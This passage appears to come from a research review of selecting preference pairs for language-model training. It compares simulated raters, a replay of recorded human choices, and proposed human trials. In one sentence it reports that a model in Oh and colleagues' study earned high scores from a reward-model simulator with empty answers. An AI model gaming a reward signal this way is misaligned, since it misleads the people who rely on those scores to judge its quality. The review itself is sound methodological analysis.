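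Their projection of a thousandfold gain needs more caution. They fitted a curve to the win rates and extended it to a million labels for their system and a billion for ordinary training. They collected at most 200,000 labels for ordinary training, so the curve extends to 5,000 times that number.

The raters were simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It drew each choice using the Bradley-Terry formula and also measured the final win rates, on prompts that the system hadn't trained on. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the model in training so that its preferences would be hard to learn, as people's are. But unlike people, it isn't affected by fatigue or shifting standards, and its only biases are those in its rewards. The empty answers in Oh and colleagues' study show that a model can score well with such a simulator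 in ways that no person would accept.

### Trials with human raters

None of these trials had people judge newly selected responses. People did answer selected questions in the robot studies by Bıyık and colleagues, but the groups were small and the options were movements, not text.

The closest equivalent for language models is a replay of recorded human choices. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which people had already compared two responses to each prompt. They hid these choices, then revealed them in batches of 50 for the pairs each rule selected. Over 50 runs, their rule predicted the remaining human choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods did. D-optimal design started well but stopped improving, while choosing the pairs with a predicted preference closest to 50% started slowly and caught up.

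This is better evidence about human preferences than a simulation, because the recorded answers contain real mistakes and disagreements. But the dataset has only one pair per prompt, so a rule that picks a pair also picks its prompt. The result therefore doesn't show whether selection helps when the prompts are fixed and the designer has to choose two responses from a pool of thirty.

A full trial with people would be expensive but feasible. A developer could train one model on selected pairs and another on random ones, using the same number of human labels, then have different raters compare the models' answers. If the model trained on selected pairs has a true win rate of 53%, detecting its advantage with 80% probability would take about 2,200 comparisons. Those comparisons would show only that one trained model is better than the other, so the developer would also have to repeat the training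 several times to test the selection method itself.

Building a replay dataset that covers every pair would be cheaper. Six responses to each of 200 prompts make 3,000 pairs, and raters could judge them all, with some repeats to measure consistency. Researchers could then replay any selection rule against random choice as often as they liked without hiring more raters. They should set aside some prompts for testing and include responses from both weak and strong models, so that they can measure how much the result depends on the pool of responses.
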